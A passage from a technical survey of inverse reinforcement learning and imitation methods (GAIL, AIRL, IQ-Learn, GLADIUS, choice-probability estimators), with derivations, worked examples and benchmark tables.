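| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants a reward and not just a policy. In the pouring task, the final learned reward was often too poor to train a new policy for a new cup position. Finn and colleagues explain that such rewards tend to describe the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

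### The link to generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models that train together, often to produce realistic images. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. If the data have distribution $p$ and the generator has distribution $q$, the best possible discriminator is $p/(p+q)$.

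An ordinary discriminator learns this ratio directly. In IRL, the analyst can calculate $q$, since it is the learner's own policy, so only $p$ is unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, replace $p$ with the maximum-entropy model:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z}{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

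They prove that training this discriminator is the same as running guided cost learning. The value of $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ matches the gradient of the maximum-entropy loss, and the generator's objective is expected reward plus entropy.

### Imitation without a usable reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why a learner that only needs a policy should infer a reward first. They start from maximum-causal-entropy IRL, allow any reward function, and add a convex regulariser $\psi(r)$:

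$$\min_r \; \psi(r) + \max_\pi\left[H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right] - \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The expression is convex in the reward and concave in the occupancy measure, so the minimum and maximum can change places. Solving for the reward first leaves a problem in the policy alone:

$$\min_\pi \; \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) - H(\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_r\left[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \psi(r)\right].$$

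The regulariser on the reward becomes a loss on the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. With no regulariser, the learner must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. That works badly with finite data, because the learner must avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. A regulariser that permits only linear rewards leads to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching if the weight vector has length at most 1, and to Syed and Schapire's game if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

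Ho and Ermon's own regulariser permits any reward of one sign and depends on the demonstrations. It turns the loss into a classification problem. Let $D(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) solves

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

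with the occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. For each pair, the best discriminator maximises $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

With $m = (\rho_E + \rho_\pi)/2$, substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\|\, m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) - 2\log 2 - \lambda H(\pi).$$

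The first two terms are the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancy measures are the same. GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator and training the policy with $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward.

Suppose the demonstrator takes the fast road on 80% of trips and the learner on 50%. The best discriminator outputs $0.8/1.3 = 0.62$ for the fast road and $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ for the slow one. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, so the learner shifts towards the fast road. Once it also takes that road on 80% of trips, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both roads, and both rewards are 0.69. This final reward alone doesn't show which road the demonstrator preferred. (In a task that can end early, it also encourages the learner to prolong the task, because every extra step earns 0.69.) *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) accordingly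 classes GAIL as a direct imitation method and puts IRL in a separate category.

GAIL was a large advance as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as demonstrators. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in simulation, about as much as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward.

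### Separating the reward from its shaping

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) keeps the reward informative by putting the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The policy's training reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. This simplifies to $f - \log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is $f$ plus an entropy bonus. When imitation succeeds, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this means $\exp f = \pi_E(a\mid s)$. For the traveller, $f$ is $\log 0.8$ on the fast road and $\log 0.2$ on the slow one. The difference is 1.39, the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate.

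However, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ equals the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which mixes immediate and later rewards. Splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ addresses this problem. The potential $h$ should absorb the shaping, and $g$ is the reward that the analyst keeps. If $g$ can depend on the action, it can still absorb some of the shaping, so Fu and colleagues restrict it to the state.

Their recovery theorem has these conditions:

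- The demonstrator follows the softmax policy of the soft Bellman equations.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Chains of links connect all the states, as in the earlier test for state-only rewards.
- Training finds the optimal $f$.

Then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the soft value function plus a constant. For the proof, set the learned $f$ equal to the true advantage:

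$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Moving every term in $s'$ to one side gives

$$g(s) - h(s) - r(s) + V(s) = \gamma\left[V(s') - h(s')\right].$$

The left side does not depend on $s'$, so $V - h$ has the same value at every state the agent can reach from $s$. The links extend this equality to all states, so $V - h$ is constant, and therefore $g - r$ is too.

### An ant without two of its legs

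Fu and colleagues first tested the theorem on random problems with 16 states and four actions. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and optimizing that reward still produced an optimal policy after they changed the transitions. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and optimizing it after the change produced a policy only slightly better than random behaviour.

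In their harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards from demonstrations. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs. The trajectory-based GAN is the method of Finn, Christiano and colleagues.

| What carried over to the damaged ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward, with a new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward, with a new policy | 130.3 |
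| State-only reward from the trajectory-based GAN, with a new policy | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. GAIL's policy did not move the damaged ant forward, although it had scored 1,358.7 on the intact ant, where the demonstrator scored 1,537.9. This supports transferring a reward instead of a policy, but AIRL had the advantage of retraining on the damaged body and reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. The comparison with the trajectory-based GAN is also weak, because that method had learned poorly even on the intact ant.

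The state-only restriction can lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, a running task where nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead learns a reward that depends on both state and action, along with a separate shaping term. But no training method can, in general, separate the reward from the shaping term using demonstrations from only one environment.

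### Objections to the recovery theorem

Real tasks rarely meet all the conditions. With random transitions, a single next state gives only a noisy estimate of the advantage. Assuming perfect training also ignores the problem of finite data that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour raised.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond to criticisms that AIRL imitates poorly, that its rewards transfer poorly and that the theorem's conditions are too idealised. For imitation, they recommend soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus and reuses old transitions. For recovering a reward, they recommend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because they prove that the reward recovered with SAC contains an extra term that depends on the old transitions.

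That proof assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward alone, while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If both follow the soft Bellman equations with the same weight on entropy, the extra terms cancel, as they do in the original theorem. The result is therefore better evidence that the learner's algorithm must fit the demonstrator's behavioural model than that SAC can never recover a reward.

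Zhang and colleagues also give a three-state example in which recovery fails even though links connect all the states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three states with probability one third, and it cannot leave the other two. If a single action has this random outcome, only the average potential of the next states matters, so unequal potentials remain possible. The original proof works if the agent instead has three deterministic actions, one leading to each state, even though a policy that chooses evenly among them produces the same average transitions.

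Their proposed replacement is $\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy. The chessboard described earlier meets this condition if the player makes each possible move some of the time, yet its reward is still ambiguous. Cao and colleagues' condition is correct in all of these cases because it treats each action separately.

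Poker is even further from the theorem's assumptions, since the cards are dealt at random and the opponent's are hidden. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) found that AIRL struggled to learn an informative reward for two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their version adds behaviour cloning to the policy's loss. Where true rewards are available for the demonstrations, it also penalises the learned reward for differing from them, though IRL methods normally don't have access to true rewards. They report faster and more stable learning than with AIRL. The experiment doesn't test the recovery theorem, because they use the unrestricted state-action reward.

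### Covering both modes or choosing one

Other divergences lead to other imitators. An $f$-divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ has the form

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. With the demonstrator as $P$ and the learner as $Q$, $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the forward KL divergence and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the reverse. Ho and Ermon show how to build a regulariser, and so an imitation algorithm, for a whole family of these divergences, including Jensen–Shannon.

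Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a road. The demonstrator passes it on the left on 49% of trips, passes it on the right on 49%, and hits it on 2%. The learner makes three small steering moves, each to the right with probability $q$, and can't remember its earlier moves. It passes the tree only if all three moves go the same way. The demonstrator's collisions are split evenly between trips with one move to the right and trips with two. Minimising each divergence over $q$ gives the following policies.

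| Loss | Passes left | Hits the tree | Passes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Reverse KL | 98% | 2% | Almost never |
| Jensen–Shannon | 98% | 2% | Almost never |

The last two losses have an equally good solution on the right. Forward KL heavily penalises a learner that rarely does something the demonstrator does often, so the learner covers both modes and hits the tree between them. Reverse KL penalises a learner for doing things the demonstrator rarely does, so the learner chooses one side.

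The result of minimizing Jensen–Shannon is less predictable and can change with the number of steering moves needed to pass the tree. If two moves are enough, the covering policy hits the tree only half of the time, and minimizing Jensen–Shannon now selects that policy. Minimizing reverse KL still selects a policy that keeps to one side and hits the tree on 5% of trips. A learner that remembered its first move could copy the demonstrator exactly, and all three divergences would then be zero.

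Behaviour cloning minimises a forward KL divergence between action probabilities. The policy step in guided cost learning instead minimises a reverse KL divergence, from the policy's trajectory distribution to the one implied by the current reward. Finn and colleagues suggest that the reverse divergence is why a limited policy trained through a learned reward can imitate behaviour that cloning cannot. But they expect the policy's behaviour to be less varied, which would matter when predicting how often drivers pass on each side.

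### Matching moments

In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu compare imitation methods by which moments each method matches. A moment here is the expected value of a function of state and action, and an adversary looks for the function whose expected value differs most between learner and demonstrator. Let $J$ be the expected total reward over $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1.

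The first option is to match reward moments. If the average difference per step is at most $\varepsilon$ for every candidate reward, and the true reward is among the candidates, then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon T.$$

A second option is to match action values in the states that the demonstrator visited, using

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_E}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E} Q^\pi(s_t,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} Q^\pi(s_t,a)\right].$$

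An action value can be as large as $T$. An error of $\varepsilon$ relative to that scale can therefore reduce the return by $\varepsilon T$ at each step, or $\varepsilon T^2$ in total, which is the same quadratic growth as in behaviour cloning's worst case.

The remaining option uses the demonstrator's action values in states the learner visits. If the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action with a loss of at most $H$, the bound is of order $\varepsilon H T$. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 5$, the three bounds are 1, 100 and 5. The second bound is useless because no policy can lose more than 100.

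| Moments | Growth of error | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $\varepsilon T$ | Practice in the environment |
| Action values, demonstrator's states | $\varepsilon T^2$ | Recordings only |
| Action values, learner's states | $\varepsilon H T$ | Practice, and a demonstrator who can answer queries |

GAIL belongs in the first row, behaviour cloning in the second and DAgger in the third. The comparison holds $\varepsilon$ fixed, but a small $\varepsilon$ is harder to reach in some cases than in others. Matching reward moments requires reinforcement learning, which can fail when the task is long or exploration is difficult.

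### Why training is unstable

Adversarial training can circle the solution without converging. Suppose the demonstrator uses two roads equally. Let $x$ be the learner's excess use of the first road and $y$ the extra reward on it. In each round, the learner adds $\alpha y$ to $x$ and the reward update simultaneously subtracts $\alpha x$ from $y$. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each round multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by 64% in 100 rounds. An entropy bonus pulls the learner back towards equal use. If it also subtracts $\alpha x$ from $x$ in each round, a learner that starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ is about 0.01 from the solution after 100 rounds.

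A discriminator that is too accurate gives the learner little guidance under GAIL. If it outputs 0.001 for one of the learner's actions and 0.0001 for another, GAIL's reward is close to zero for both. AIRL's reward is the log odds, which are −6.9 and −9.2, so the first action still gets a higher reward.

Evidence for the usual remedies is uneven:

- **Single state-action pairs.** The evidence is strongest for comparing pairs instead of whole trajectories. On the intact ant, AIRL scored 1,238.6 and the trajectory-based GAN 460.6 with the same number of samples. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory discriminator easily overfits.
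- **Entropy bonuses.** Ho and Ermon found a slight but statistically significant gain on the reaching task with four demonstrations. They used no entropy bonus on the other eight tasks.
- **Small policy steps.** Guided cost learning and GAIL both limit how far the policy can move in one update, so that noisy gradients or a poor early reward do less damage.
- **Old samples.** A reward can lose what it learned from earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. Fu and colleagues mix in samples from the previous 20 rounds, which they describe as a partial remedy.
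- **More policy updates.** Zhang and colleagues run several for each discriminator update to reduce overfitting.
- **Supervised losses.** Silue and colleagues found that cloning can improve the policy so quickly that the discriminator sees few bad actions and may overfit, so they had to add random regularisation as well.

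## Losses on action values, without repeated reinforcement learning

Adversarial methods train a reward and a policy against each other, and this contest makes their training unstable. Under the soft Bellman equations, a single function is enough, because the action values $Q$ determine both. With $V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, the policy is $\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V_Q(s))$, and rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward,

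$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_Q(s').$$

An analyst can therefore search over action values and calculate the reward at the end, without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. ValueWalk, the Bayesian sampler described earlier, saves time in the same way.

### One objective over Q

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, call the map from $Q$ to $r_Q$ the inverse soft Bellman operator. For a fixed policy it is one-to-one, so every reward corresponds to exactly one set of action values. They substitute $r_Q$ into Ho and Ermon's regularised problem. The best policy for a given $Q$ is $\pi_Q$, so the search over policies disappears, leaving

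$$\max_Q \; \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\, g\left(r_Q(s,a)\right) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_Q(s_0)\right].$$

The concave function $g$ sets the regulariser. Choosing $g(x) = x - x^2/(4\alpha)$ penalises squared rewards and corresponds to the $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures. Limiting the size of the rewards gives the total variation distance instead, and limiting how sharply they change gives the Wasserstein distance. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, but it is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network representing $Q$.

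Removing the penalty shows what the rest of the objective does. By the same cancellation as in the maximum-entropy likelihood, $\sum \rho_E\left[V_Q(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V_Q(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}[V_Q(s_0)]$. The objective then reduces to $\sum \rho_E \log \pi_Q(a \mid s)$, which is behaviour cloning. With the squared penalty it becomes

$$\min_Q \; -\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\log\pi_Q(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r_Q(s,a)^2.$$

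Adding the same constant to every action value in a state doesn't change the first term, so only the penalty determines the constant for each state. The penalty favours small rewards.

At the junction where exit $a$ leads to road X, the driver takes $a$ on 73% of her trips because her reward for road X is 1 higher than for road Y. With a very light penalty, IQ-Learn's objective assigns exit $a$ a reward 0.5 higher than exit $b$, and road X a reward 0.5 higher than road Y, because splitting the preference over two steps makes the squared rewards in the penalty smaller. After the council swaps the roads, she would take each exit half of the time under this reward, but the correct prediction is 27% for exit $a$. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so cannot simply be reused in a new environment.

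### Online and offline training

Estimating $\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s_0)]$ from starting states led to overfitting. The cancellation above works for any policy's trajectories, so Garg and colleagues replace the term with an average of $V_Q(s) - \gamma V_Q(s')$ over observed transitions. The offline version takes all its transitions from the demonstrations, while the online version takes half from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own practice. When actions are continuous, the log-sum-exp is too hard to compute, so they train a separate policy network to approximate $\pi_Q$. The network's updates lower the same objective that the policy is supposed to minimise, so they do not bring back the adversarial contest over rewards.

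With one demonstration of each task, the online version came close to the demonstrator on simulated robots.

| Task | Demonstrator | IQ-Learn | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098.3 | 5,076.6 | 3,080.0 |
| Ant | 4,700.0 | 4,362.9 | 2,299.1 |
| Humanoid | 5,312.8 | 5,227.1 | 232.6 |

GAIL had matched its demonstrator on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests, so its failure here may come from the single demonstration or from differences in training. Offline, IQ-Learn matched the demonstrator on a two-link swinging task with one trajectory. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the demonstrator in the Atari game Space Invaders and came close in Pong and Breakout.

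On Hopper, a one-legged running task, the inferred rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true rewards. This is encouraging, but correlation ignores the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them, and the environment was the same in training and testing.

### The dispute over Bellman errors

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, object that occupancy matching controls only an average error. They show that the difference in expected reward between demonstrator and learner equals the average amount by which the learner's action values $Q$ violate the Bellman equation over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. If the violation is +1 on half of the demonstrator's visits and −1 on the rest, the average is zero even though the equation fails at every visit. They conclude that one cannot calculate the reward from a $Q$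 obtained by occupancy matching.

The objection assumes a particular reward against which to check the Bellman equation. IQ-Learn defines its reward as $r_Q$, so the equation holds automatically for that reward. However, the method does not ensure that $r_Q$ is the driver's own reward, as the junction example shows. The real disagreement is over whether a preference for small rewards or outside knowledge of some of the rewards should determine the numbers that her choices leave open.

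### GLADIUS, step by step

Kang and colleagues use outside knowledge. Their estimator, GLADIUS, requires the true reward of one action $a_s$ in every state, the anchor action. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{a=a_s}\left(r(s,a_s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s') \mid s,a_s] - Q(s,a_s)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term fixes the differences between action values within each state. The second term, the squared Bellman error for the anchor action, fixes the level of those values. The true action values minimise both terms, so any minimiser of the sum also minimises each term.

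The expectation over $s'$ is a problem because each record contains only one next state. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. Without discounting, the correct action value is 5, but the squared error for a single record is 25 either way, which is the variance of the next state's value. Training on this error would distort $Q$ by making the next states' values too similar. IQ-Learn's squared penalty has the same bias if it uses one recorded next state at a time.

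GLADIUS removes the variance with a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, which predicts the average value of the next state. Each round has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$.
2. Hold $Q$ fixed and move $\zeta(s,a)$ towards $V_Q(s')$ by one gradient step.
3. Hold $\zeta$ fixed and change $Q$ by one gradient step, lowering the likelihood loss plus, for anchor actions, the squared one-record error minus $\gamma^2(V_Q(s') - \zeta(s,a))^2$.

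In the example, $\zeta = 5$, so the correction subtracts 25 and leaves zero, which is the true Bellman error. After training, the reward is $\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. The analyst does not need to estimate transition probabilities and can also omit $\zeta$ if transitions are deterministic.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the true action values in the states that the demonstrator reaches. With $N$ recorded transitions and $T$ gradient steps, their bound on the typical error has a part that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ and a part that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ at best. Even at that rate, halving the second part takes 16 times as many steps. The main assumptions are:

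- The demonstrator follows the soft Bellman policy, and the analyst knows her discount factor and the anchor rewards.
- Some setting of the $Q$ network represents the true action values exactly.
- Small changes in the weights can move the network's predictions at all the sampled points independently, throughout the region that training explores.
- The step sizes shrink in proportion to $1/t$.

The assumption about independent predictions leads to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 \ge c\,(L - L^*)$, where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The gradient is then zero only at a global minimum, even if the loss is not convex. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the assumption with high probability.

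The paper's largest test doesn't seem to meet the theorem's condition of independent predictions, which requires at least as many weights as predictions. The training data contained 80,000 states with two actions each, while a network with two hidden layers of 10 units has only about 1,200 weights if each state variable is a single input. The good result in that test is therefore evidence from simulation that the theorem does not explain.

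### Buses again

The test used a simulated version of Harold Zurcher's engine-replacement problem. Keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Mileage rises by 1 to 4 units each period, to a maximum of 20. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.95$. The table gives the average percentage error of the inferred rewards, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
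|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point, given the exact transitions and the form of the reward | 3.62% | 0.71% | 0.40% |
| GLADIUS | 3.44% | 0.52% | 0.12% |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13% | 112.98% | 119.18% |
| Behaviour cloning | 80.55% | 72.17% | 46.45% |

With 1,000 buses and 100 irrelevant state variables, GLADIUS's error was 11.35%, and IQ-Learn's was 321.1%. Methods that need a list of all the states could not run on a problem that large.

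The comparison with IQ-Learn is weaker evidence than it appears, because IQ-Learn doesn't use an anchor. Its reward could differ from the true one by potential shaping and score very poorly while still explaining the manager's choices. GLADIUS also seems to have had an advantage over the nested fixed-point method. GLADIUS's estimates of the replacement reward were within 0.02 of −5 at every mileage, which suggests that replacement was the anchor and that GLADIUS was given the true replacement cost. The nested method had to estimate that cost.

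The weighting also hides errors at high mileages. With data from 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated the reward for keeping an engine at mileage 10 as −13.7, but the true value was −10. The nested method, which assumed that the reward was linear in mileage, estimated −9.7.

A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate action values either. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant $C$ to every value changes the Bellman error by only $(1-\gamma)C$. With 50 buses, both action values at mileage 1 were about 0.5 too low, but the two rewards were off by less than 0.1. This kind of error does little harm if the analyst wants the reward, because subtracting the discounted next-state value removes most of it.

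For pure imitation, Kang and colleagues recommend behaviour cloning, which minimises only the first of GLADIUS's two terms. On three simple control tasks, the two methods scored within a few percentage points of each other.

### Choice probabilities first

Economists had found a way to avoid repeated planning long before. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) estimates how often people choose each action, then infers the reward from those frequencies. Under softmax choice, $\log\pi(a \mid s) - \log\pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$, so differences in action values can be computed directly from the frequencies.

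The bus problem is especially easy because a new engine erases the past. Replacement has the same action value at every mileage, so differences in $V$ between mileages depend only on how likely replacement is. For mileage $x$ and next mileage $x'$, this gives

$$r(x,\text{keep}) - r(x,\text{replace}) = \log\frac{\pi(\text{keep} \mid x)}{\pi(\text{replace} \mid x)} + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(\text{replace} \mid x')\right] - \log\pi(\text{replace} \mid 1)\right).$$

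In the simulated problem, the manager replaces 9.3% of engines at mileage 1, and 27%, 54%, 77% and 90% at mileages 2 to 5. At mileage 1, the log odds of keeping the engine are 2.28. The log probability of replacement averages −0.57 over the four possible next mileages and is −2.38 at mileage 1. The formula gives $2.28 + 0.95 \times 1.81 = 4.00$, which equals the true difference between −1 and −5.

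Most problems have no such reset. If the reward is linear in features, the action values are $Q(s,a) = \theta^\top h(s,a) + e(s,a)$, where

$$h(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s',a')\right], \qquad e(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(s',a') - \log\pi(a' \mid s')\right].$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the demonstrator takes next. The term $h$ is the expected discounted total of the features if she continues as usual, and $e$ is the expected total of her later entropy terms. Neither depends on $\theta$, so the analyst calculates them once and then fits $\theta$ with an ordinary softmax regression. Hotz and Miller's version first requires him to estimate the transition probabilities, which becomes impractical when there are many state variables. Rare choices are another weakness. If an action's true frequency is 2% and the record shows 1%, its estimated log probability is off by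 0.69.

*Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2025) removes the need for transition probabilities. Both equations have the form of a value equation for the demonstrator's policy, so temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique, can solve them from recorded sequences $(s,a,s',a')$. It adjusts each prediction towards the observed term plus the discounted next prediction. One version approximates $h$ and $e$ with weighted sums of chosen functions and solves a linear system. Another runs a series of flexible regressions, each using the previous one's predictions.

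Kang and colleagues warn that repeated regressions can diverge, even with unlimited data. This risk should be smaller here than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, because the recorded actions come from the policy whose values the regressions estimate. Rawat and Rust think combining temporal-difference learning with two-step estimation is a promising way to connect the two fields.

### Classification and regression

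SCIRL, which Klein and colleagues published in 2012, uses the same feature totals $h$. Arora and Doshi describe it as a classifier that takes states as inputs, uses the demonstrated actions as labels, and scores each action by $\theta^\top h(s,a)$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that gives the demonstrated actions the highest scores, and this $\theta$ also serves as the reward weights. SCIRL's feature totals never change because they follow the demonstrator's policy, whereas policy matching assumes optimal behaviour under the current reward and has to recalculate its totals whenever that reward changes. SCIRL has no entropy term $e$, which makes sense for a demonstrator who always acts optimally but not for one who follows the soft Bellman equations. An extension called CSI adds a regression for cases where the transition probabilities are unknown.

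Van der Laan and co-authors return to softmax choice in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates $\log\pi(a \mid s)$. If the analyst knows the reward of one action $a_0$ in each state, the remaining unknown is the value function, which satisfies the linear equation from the section on identification. He can solve it by regression. He starts with a guess $v_0$ and repeatedly fits a function $v_{k+1}(s)$ to the targets

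$$r(s,a_0) - \log\hat\pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\,v_k(s'),$$

using the records in which the demonstrator chose $a_0$. A final regression of $v(s')$ on $(s,a)$ gives the expected next value, and with it the reward of every action.

This approach has the advantage of working with any good classifier and any good regression method. But it can take as many rounds of regression as value iteration takes passes, which is many when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Classifier errors also carry over into every later round, whereas GLADIUS fits the choices and the Bellman equation together.

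### Shortening the inner loop

An analyst can also keep the usual search over rewards and do less planning between updates. Neu and Szepesvári had suggested running the inner and outer loops in parallel. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li, Garcia and Hong, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm with a convergence proof. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's soft action values, improves the policy once, samples a trajectory from it, and updates the reward using the difference between the reward's gradients on the demonstrated and sampled trajectories. The reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach the maximum of the likelihood if the reward is linear, but with a neural-network reward it is only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero,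 which may not be the best reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu address how much exploration a learner needs. Suppose a task consists of 20 left-or-right choices and only one sequence earns a reward. A learner that always starts at the beginning may have to try about a million sequences. If it can start from states in a demonstration, it can first learn the last choice from the state just before it, then the second-last, and so on, which takes at most 40 tries.

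However, the learner trains mainly in states the demonstrator visited. If it later leaves those states, its errors can grow with the square of the task's length, as in behaviour cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose mixing these resets with ordinary starts. Their approach needs an environment that can start from any chosen state, which is easy to arrange in most simulators but hard with a real car.

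### When there are only recordings

If a driver passes an exit 100 times without taking it, her probability of taking it could be 1% or 0.01%. Both fit the data, but the exit's action value differs by 4.6 between them. In states she never reached, any estimate of $Q$ is an extrapolation, as with the high-mileage buses.

Planning makes such errors worse. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5, and a planner will choose that action. An online learner would try the action and correct the estimate, but offline the error remains. The next reward update then penalises the action because the demonstrator never took it, so the inferred reward partly compensates for errors in the estimated values.

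Errors in a learned dynamics model enter the inferred reward through the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Suppose an exit leads to a bridge on 80% of trips, but the model estimates 90%. If the bridge is worth 10 more than the alternative and $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred reward for the exit is 0.9 too low, so the driver appears to dislike the exit. An analyst who plans with the same wrong model will still predict her old trips correctly, because the errors in the reward and the model cancel. His predictions go wrong only when he corrects the model or uses the reward elsewhere.

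More varied recordings help. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a few demonstrations with a larger set of recordings of other, exploratory behaviour. They learn a dynamics model from these recordings and use it to simulate short continuations. The planner lowers the values of simulated actions that the recordings do not support, to avoid relying on the model's errors. A separate generator, also trained on the recordings, produces the states that the current policy would reach, and the reward update compares them with the demonstrations. In their tests, the policies beat behaviour cloning and methods that fix the reward in advance. They did not test whether the rewards were correct.

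### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information about transitions | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Transition probabilities, for planning at every update | A form for the reward |
| Hotz and Miller | Transition probabilities, estimated once | Accurate choice frequencies |
| Adusumilli and Eckardt | Recorded next states and actions | Linear reward |
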